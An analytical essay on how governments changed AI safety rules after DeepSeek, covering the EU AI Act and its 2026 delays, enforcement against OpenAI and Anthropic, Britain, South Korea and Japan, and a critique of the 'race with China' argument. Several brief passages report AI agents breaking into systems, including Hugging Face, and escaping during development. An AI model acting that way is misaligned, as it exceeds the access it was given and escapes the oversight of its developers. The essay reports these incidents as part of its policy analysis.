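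ChatGPT was also a foreign breakthrough, but the lawmakers mainly discussed copyright, data security and what the technology might do. They also gave some weight to competitiveness and rejected a proposal to make companies get permission before training on copyrighted material, partly because it could have seriously hindered a young industry.

### The attempt by France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, Italy, France and Germany tried to remove most of the new duties. Their paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. They would face no penalties at first. The three governments also opposed stricter duties for the most powerful models.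 They wanted European companies to emerge and represent Europe's values in the "global race of AI".

France had itself proposed covering general-purpose models about 18 months earlier, as Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Fortune (2023) reported that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the year before, led the company's lobbying. In October, according to VentureBeat, O warned that the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form.

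ChatGPT was already a year old when France reversed its position, so its release alone can't explain the change. France had a domestic company to protect, Mistral, which explains the timing better. The American lead may still have influenced the French position through Mistral's lobbying, since the company argued that European start-ups needed lighter rules to catch up.

The governments lost on their main demands. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" in the deal of December 2023. The deal set binding duties, with stricter ones for models with systemic risk. Companies that broke them could be fined €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual sales. Codes of practice remained as a way to comply with the law rather than a replacement for it. Two days after the deal, Macron was still complaining that "we are very far from the Chinese and the Americans"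 (Brussels Signal, 2023). France nevertheless joined the other governments in approving the Act in February 2024.

By contrast, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Mistral, the German start-up Aleph Alpha and the largest technology companies undermined the Act. A comparison with Parliament's June text gives this some support. Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce its risks, whereas the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Mistral's 2023 models fell well below that threshold.

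The last round of bargaining tightened the rules in one respect and loosened them in another. A compromise in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated November 28, would have set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than in the final Act, and so covered fewer models. But it would also have required developers of all general-purpose models to evaluate them by standard methods. The final Act requires most developers to document their evaluations, but requires standardized evaluations only for systemic-risk models.

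### The Draghi report and the liability proposal

The next push to loosen European rules began before DeepSeek became famous. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested a year earlier. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. About 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. Draghi partly blamed overlapping regulation, along with scarce investment and a divided European market. His warning followed years of slow growth rather than a single breakthrough.

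On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, which had made little progress since September 2022. DeepSeek had released R1 three weeks before the announcement, and Vice President Vance criticized European regulation in Paris that same day, but the timing alone does not establish that either event led to the withdrawal.

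France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election, according to Kraus. The EU had also adopted a separate law in October 2024 that made producers liable for defective software, including AI, which weakened the case for the directive. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Financial Times that the Commission was cutting rules to help Europe compete and not giving in to American pressure. Her denial is weak evidence, since no official would want to admit giving in. The withdrawal still counts as loosening because the Commission abandoned a published draft.

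### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU technology laws. The part about AI became Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. Most of the high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
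| Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI for making sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
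| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

One delay loosened domestic safety rules for 16 months and the other for a year. But the same regulation banned two more uses of AI and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Lawmakers also shortened one of the delays the Commission had proposed, which would have given existing systems until February 2027 to mark their output.

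Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the high-risk duties were delayed because companies first needed technical standards and guidelines. The standards were late. The Commission's original proposal tied the start of the duties to when the standards and guidelines became available, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. The delay can therefore be explained without fear of DeepSeek.

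There are at least three other possible causes. Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the AI Act, and the administration also threatened tariffs over foreign technology rules. European companies complained about the cost of complying, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The European elections of June 2024 had also moved Parliament to the right, and more of its members wanted to cut regulation.

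The EU's choice of which rules to delay helps to separate these causes. The Commission refused to pause the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule in August 2025, about six months after the DeepSeek shock. The omnibus instead delayed rules that affect a much wider range of businesses, including banks, employers and makers of machinery. If the EU had mainly wanted to help Mistral catch up with OpenAI and DeepSeek, it would have started with the general-purpose duties. American trade pressure should also have been strongest against those duties, because they apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta.

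Compliance costs and late standards are the explanation that best fits this pattern. The pattern doesn't rule out a broader fear of falling behind, since Draghi had worried that European companies were slow to use AI as well as to build it. American pressure may also have made the Commission more willing to make concessions somewhere.

DeepSeek did expose a gap in the AI Act. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token (roughly, a piece of a word) of training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underlying R1. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A model close to the best in the world therefore fell outside the automatic presumption. The Commission can still classify such a model on other grounds,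 such as its capabilities, but officials must decide to do so. No politician had to vote for this gap, which makes it an example of the dismantling "by default" that Gravey and Jordan describe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and used it within about two months. Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among these developers. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

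On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The requests followed the summer's break-ins by the two companies' AI agents. These accidents explain the Commission's action, like the American accord of September, much better than any rival's progress does.

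It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it applies to models that a company is still testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. These agents escaped during development, which is when the Act is weakest if the lawyers are right.

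The companies under scrutiny are also American, so strict enforcement does European developers little harm and might even help them. It therefore doesn't show that the EU would be equally strict with a European company developing frontier AI.

### Britain

Britain began by funding AI testing rather than passing a law. In 2023 it promised £100 million for a group that became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill.

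In February 2025, shortly after the Paris summit, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus notes that the institute also dropped bias from its work, after promising in 2023 to study it. The Guardian reported that month that ministers had delayed the AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. If so, the government was more worried about offending Washington than about losing to DeepSeek. The government had also published its plan to use AI for economic growth on January 13, a week before DeepSeek released R1. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) instead urged Britain and the EU to lead on AI safety because the United States was stepping back.

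On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He justified this by warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, not by citing a rival's lead. He did not propose immediate domestic rules. Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September.

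### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, the day DeepSeek released V3 and almost a month before R1. The law took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage safety risks. Companies must also tell users when they use generative AI and take extra care in "high-impact" fields such as health care. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

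The government then promised not to impose fines for at least a year. This grace period, which officials chose after DeepSeek, weakened the law in practice without changing its text. They said companies needed time to prepare, which is plausible for a new law whose detailed rules were finished only shortly before it took effect. But President Lee Jae-myung had also won the June 2025 election promising to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, which gave his government a reason to be lenient with companies regardless of DeepSeek.

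Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 whose main purpose is to promote research and use. It relies on companies to cooperate with the government and contains no fines. A stricter law was a realistic option, because in early 2024 a working group in the ruling party had proposed binding duties for developers of the most powerful models. Japan appears to have dropped that plan, but a government panel's draft advice had already favored relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures in December 2024, before R1. Japanese officials worried that the country lagged in AI, but that worry had built up over years.

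### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments outside the United States also restricted DeepSeek itself within weeks of R1's release.

| Place | Measure in early 2025 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | On January 30 the data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Privacy: DeepSeek gave an inadequate account of how it used the data and denied that EU law applied to it |
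| Taiwan | On January 31 the digital ministry told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use it | Security: data could leak or cross the border |
| Australia | On February 4 the government banned it from official devices and systems | Security: an unacceptable risk to government data |
| South Korea | Several ministries blocked it in early February, and downloads of the app stopped on February 15 | Security at the ministries, and privacy for the public app |

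The timing of these measures and the reasons officials gave link them to DeepSeek's app, but there is little evidence that they came from a fear of losing the AI race. R1's quality mattered because it made the app popular enough to worry officials. Some governments had also restricted Chinese technology before R1. Australia had banned TikTok from government devices in 2023, and Taiwan had restricted Chinese technology in government since 2019.

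Italy's authority had blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, also over privacy, so it treated an American breakthrough much as it later treated a Chinese one. In South Korea, downloads of DeepSeek resumed in April 2025 after the company changed its privacy policy. DeepSeek was no weaker as a competitor by then, which suggests that privacy was the Korean regulator's real concern.

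## How companies and politicians use the race argument

A government that cuts safety rules after a rival's advance may be reacting to the advance or using it to justify a cut it already wanted. One way to tell is to check when people began making the race argument and what they wanted at the time. American technology companies were warning that regulation would help China years before DeepSeek released R1, and they used that warning against whatever rule Congress or a state was considering.

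### An argument older than DeepSeek

In April 2018 a news photographer captured the notes that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had brought to a congressional hearing. In them he called US technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected this and similar statements in 2023. It followed the argument through three areas of policy:

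- In antitrust, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in 2021 that bills to limit the power of large platforms threatened national security. Former defense officials then sent a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.
- In privacy, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned in 2022 that a federal privacy bill could hurt American companies in an AI race with China.
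- In industrial policy, a national commission under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and then a private group that he also chaired, used competition with China to argue for more government support for AI.

AI Now gathered examples but did not count how often people used the argument or how often it succeeded. It also reports that the argument failed in July 2021, when President Biden's order on competition explicitly rejected the idea that the United States should tolerate domestic monopolies to beat foreign ones.

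Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) begins its history in 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge program to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that September, would let China take the lead in AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta had by then spent more than $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The same group ran advertisements about the race again in 2025, while its chief executive argued against state AI laws. These campaigns were already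 using the race argument before DeepSeek gave them a new example.

### The March 2025 submissions

In March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek shook the stock market, companies sent the White House their suggestions for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal, including those for faster data center construction and looser copyright limits on training data. Abiri reports that OpenAI also proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and objected to a "patchwork" of AI rules. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models.

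Both companies would have gained from these changes even if China had no AI industry. DeepSeek may still have led them to ask for more, or to ask more urgently. Comparing these submissions with their requests from 2023 and 2024 would help show whether it did, but counting words in a single document can't show this.

### What studies of rhetoric can't prove

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted statements from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony, into three themes. Technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses. One theme was "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. Both critics and admirers of the industry among the senators could share this belief, and several senators repeated it after witnesses had raised it. But Leach set out to look for the industry's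 influence, which made it easier to find, and the senators may have held these views before the hearings.

Even a close match between companies' requests and government policy is weak evidence that the requests influenced the policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examines the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, which counts against the idea that they overwhelm officials with technical material. The paper also cites earlier studies that found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. In one study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

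The 2025 Action Plan discouraged state AI rules, as OpenAI and Google had wanted. But Trump's officials already favored deregulation, so they might have written the same plan without either company's submission. Public comments also leave out private meetings, where companies may have more influence. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has said policymakers who favored AI regulation changed their tone when he brought up China. He is not a neutral judge of his own persuasiveness, but lobbyists probably wouldn't keep using the argument if they thought it useless.

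Some researchers dispute that the race exists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluded that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of a US-China race to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Transformer's history is not independent support, because it draws on interviews and on a forthcoming paper that he co-wrote, but it adds evidence from Chinese policy. The "AI Plus" program never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has not tried to pool the country's computing power in one national project.

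Chinese leaders nevertheless describe AI as a contest. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri also quotes Gao Wen, the government adviser, who wrote in 2025 that major powers were competing over AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is more convincing about a race to superintelligence than about competition in general.

American officials could also sincerely believe they were in a race with China even if China was not racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report in which senior Biden officials said in background conversations that they calculated every move to keep China from winning. Such remarks are better evidence of belief than a speech, though weaker than internal records. The same administration issued Executive Order 14110 and restricted chip exports, so believing in a race evidently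 did not make these officials give up on safety rules.

### Three premises

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* sets aside the motives of people who make the race argument and asks what would have to be true for it to make sense. It identifies three premises:

1. A burst of speed creates a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, although it means that the drag is high.
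3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than hurried and lightly regulated development takes away.

The general case for sacrificing safety rules needs all three. Even without them, a government could have good reason to repeal a particular costly rule that protects nobody, whether or not there is a race.

### Whether a lead lasts

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index and notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. American companies also attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared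 with $9.3 billion for Chinese companies.

Test scores can exaggerate how far a rival has caught up, because the gap has to shrink as both sides approach full marks. The estimate of a three-to-eight-month American lead in mid-2026 suggests the lead is short but has not disappeared.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain why a leader's speed can help its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. But the release proved that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

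Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories and practical skills that a rival can't copy from a paper. This suggests that a lasting lead in AI is more likely to come from chips than from models, and rules on testing models do little to slow chip production.

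Some people think a lead in models could last because they expect AI to start improving itself, so that a lead of a few months would grow before anyone could close it. This is a better argument than past test scores. A widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner centered on AI's decisive strategic importance, and Transformer reports that similar ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT.

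Arbel and Tokson reply that improvements usually get harder to find, and that shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader down. The test scores can't resolve this disagreement because they come from a time when people still did most AI research. If China's TC260 committee was right to warn in September 2026 that AI had begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, the first premise is more plausible now than it was in early 2025. But AI that improves itself is also harder to control, so cutting safety rules could do more harm.

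### What safety rules cost

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to put a number on the second premise in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He is sympathetic to the AI safety movement. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, and reasoned as follows:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million on similar tests.
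2. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would therefore add at most 0.1 percent.
3. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests themselves. They suggested a total of about 1 percent.
4. The next round of rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1 percent.

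He put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one. If training costs rise by 2 percent, the same money buys less training, and the advantage falls to about 9.8 to one.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so his figures can be converted into time. If each doubling of computing power corresponds to the same amount of time, a 2 percent increase in costs reduces the lead by log₁₀(1.02), or 0.86 percent, which is three to six days. The table applies the same calculation to larger changes he considers.

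| Change | A tenfold advantage becomes | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise 2% | 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| Training costs rise 10%, if he is wrong by a large factor | 9.1 | 2–4 weeks |
| Training costs double, after ten such burdens | 5 | 4–7 months |
| The US allows large sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 | 8–17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how many chips each country would add in 2026. It is only roughly comparable with the other rows, but the difference is very large. If the American lead is three to eight months, the safety rules in the first row would barely reduce it, while the burdens in the third row could erase most or all of it.

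Alexander's inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the cost of training. If a smaller developer spends $1 billion on a model, $25 million of testing adds 2.5 percent to the cost. The same tenfold allowance for staff and delay raises that to 25 percent. This is a good reason to apply such rules only to the largest developers.

Expressing delay as a percentage of cost also hides the effect of mandatory waiting periods. The testing order that Trump canceled included 90 days of government access, about as long as the low estimate of the American lead. But a developer could keep doing research while it waited, so the wait would delay customers' access more than development of the next model.

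Some other kinds of regulation have burdened companies much more. According to Abiri, Baidu held back its chatbot for roughly six months while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment, though the assessment largely concerned censorship. Abiri also cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks hardest. Alexander worries more about laws such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which could discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI at all. Even so, China largely caught up while its companies had to follow binding national AI rules.

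OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of rules is the best argument for the second premise. Dozens of different state laws can slow a company down even if none is expensive on its own, and Alexander's estimate covers only a few laws with similar requirements. But the objection supports a single national standard, and the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal safety law.

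Abiri makes the opposite claim, that good regulation can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40 percent for firms that tested products under its supervision. The median time the FDA took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. Both figures compare efficient regulation with slow regulation, so they are evidence that a government can make safety reviews faster, but not that a company finishes sooner with a review than without one.

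### Whether speed brings security

Dario Amodei has made the most careful case for the third premise. In 2023 he told the Senate that AI could pose extremely grave threats to national security within two to three years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and use their lead to bargain. A wide lead could then allow them to be more cautious, as in the basic race model.

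Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further than Amodei. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Amodei's strategy would allow the United States to use some of a lead to work on safety, but Hegseth does not indicate in that quote when the country would be far enough ahead to do so.

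Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less secure by encouraging cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, making biological weapons easier to build in the medium term, and eventually leading companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. Since rivals soon copy new capabilities, the country also faces the same dangers from abroad. Arbel and Tokson add that much of China's nuclear arsenal is not connected to networks, so even a large AI lead might not neutralize it. A government that feared losing its deterrent might attack first.

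Most of this is reasoning about events that have not happened. Recent incidents support the narrower point that careless development can itself create security problems. In 2023 a hacker stole internal details about OpenAI's AI, and in 2026 the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face. If a rival can steal a model, developing it faster also helps the rival. But these incidents don't show whether the United States would be safer if China reached the most powerful AI first, the outcome Amodei and Hegseth fear most.

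### The same argument for stricter measures

Anthropic also invoked China in its March 2025 submission, but partly to ask for more government oversight. It wanted federal agencies to be able to quickly assess any powerful AI system for national security risks. The race argument supports security requirements for developers especially well. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the same protections would hinder Chinese spies. Location checks on chips could help enforce both safety agreements and export controls.

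Governments have also restricted rival products on security grounds. The Czech government barred DeepSeek from state administration in July 2025, five months after Australia imposed a similar ban, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A government can impose such a ban without believing in a race, but people in the United States have cited the race to argue both for and against these bans.

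In July 2026, as officials considered restricting open-weight models, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese companies were closing the gap by copying American models. On July 24, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter arguing that open models were vital to American leadership, which more than 100 companies signed. The Internet Governance Project describes the dispute in *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) and considers it incoherent to seek China's cooperation in slowing AI while denying it chips. The two aims work against each other in negotiations, but a government can consistently require its developers to guard their models against theft while testing them for safety.

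Each company's version of the race argument suited its business. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheap Chinese models, while Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind. Their executives may still have been sincere, since people tend to believe what suits their employer.

Another test, Alexander suggests, is whether people who oppose safety rules because of the race also oppose selling China the chips that would help it catch up. As Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks opposed safety rules but wanted looser chip controls, which by Alexander's figures would reduce America's lead far more than safety rules would. Sacks argued that America wins if the world runs on its technology, and that selling chips abroad helps achieve this. His position is consistent, but it depends on a different view from Alexander's of what the race is for.
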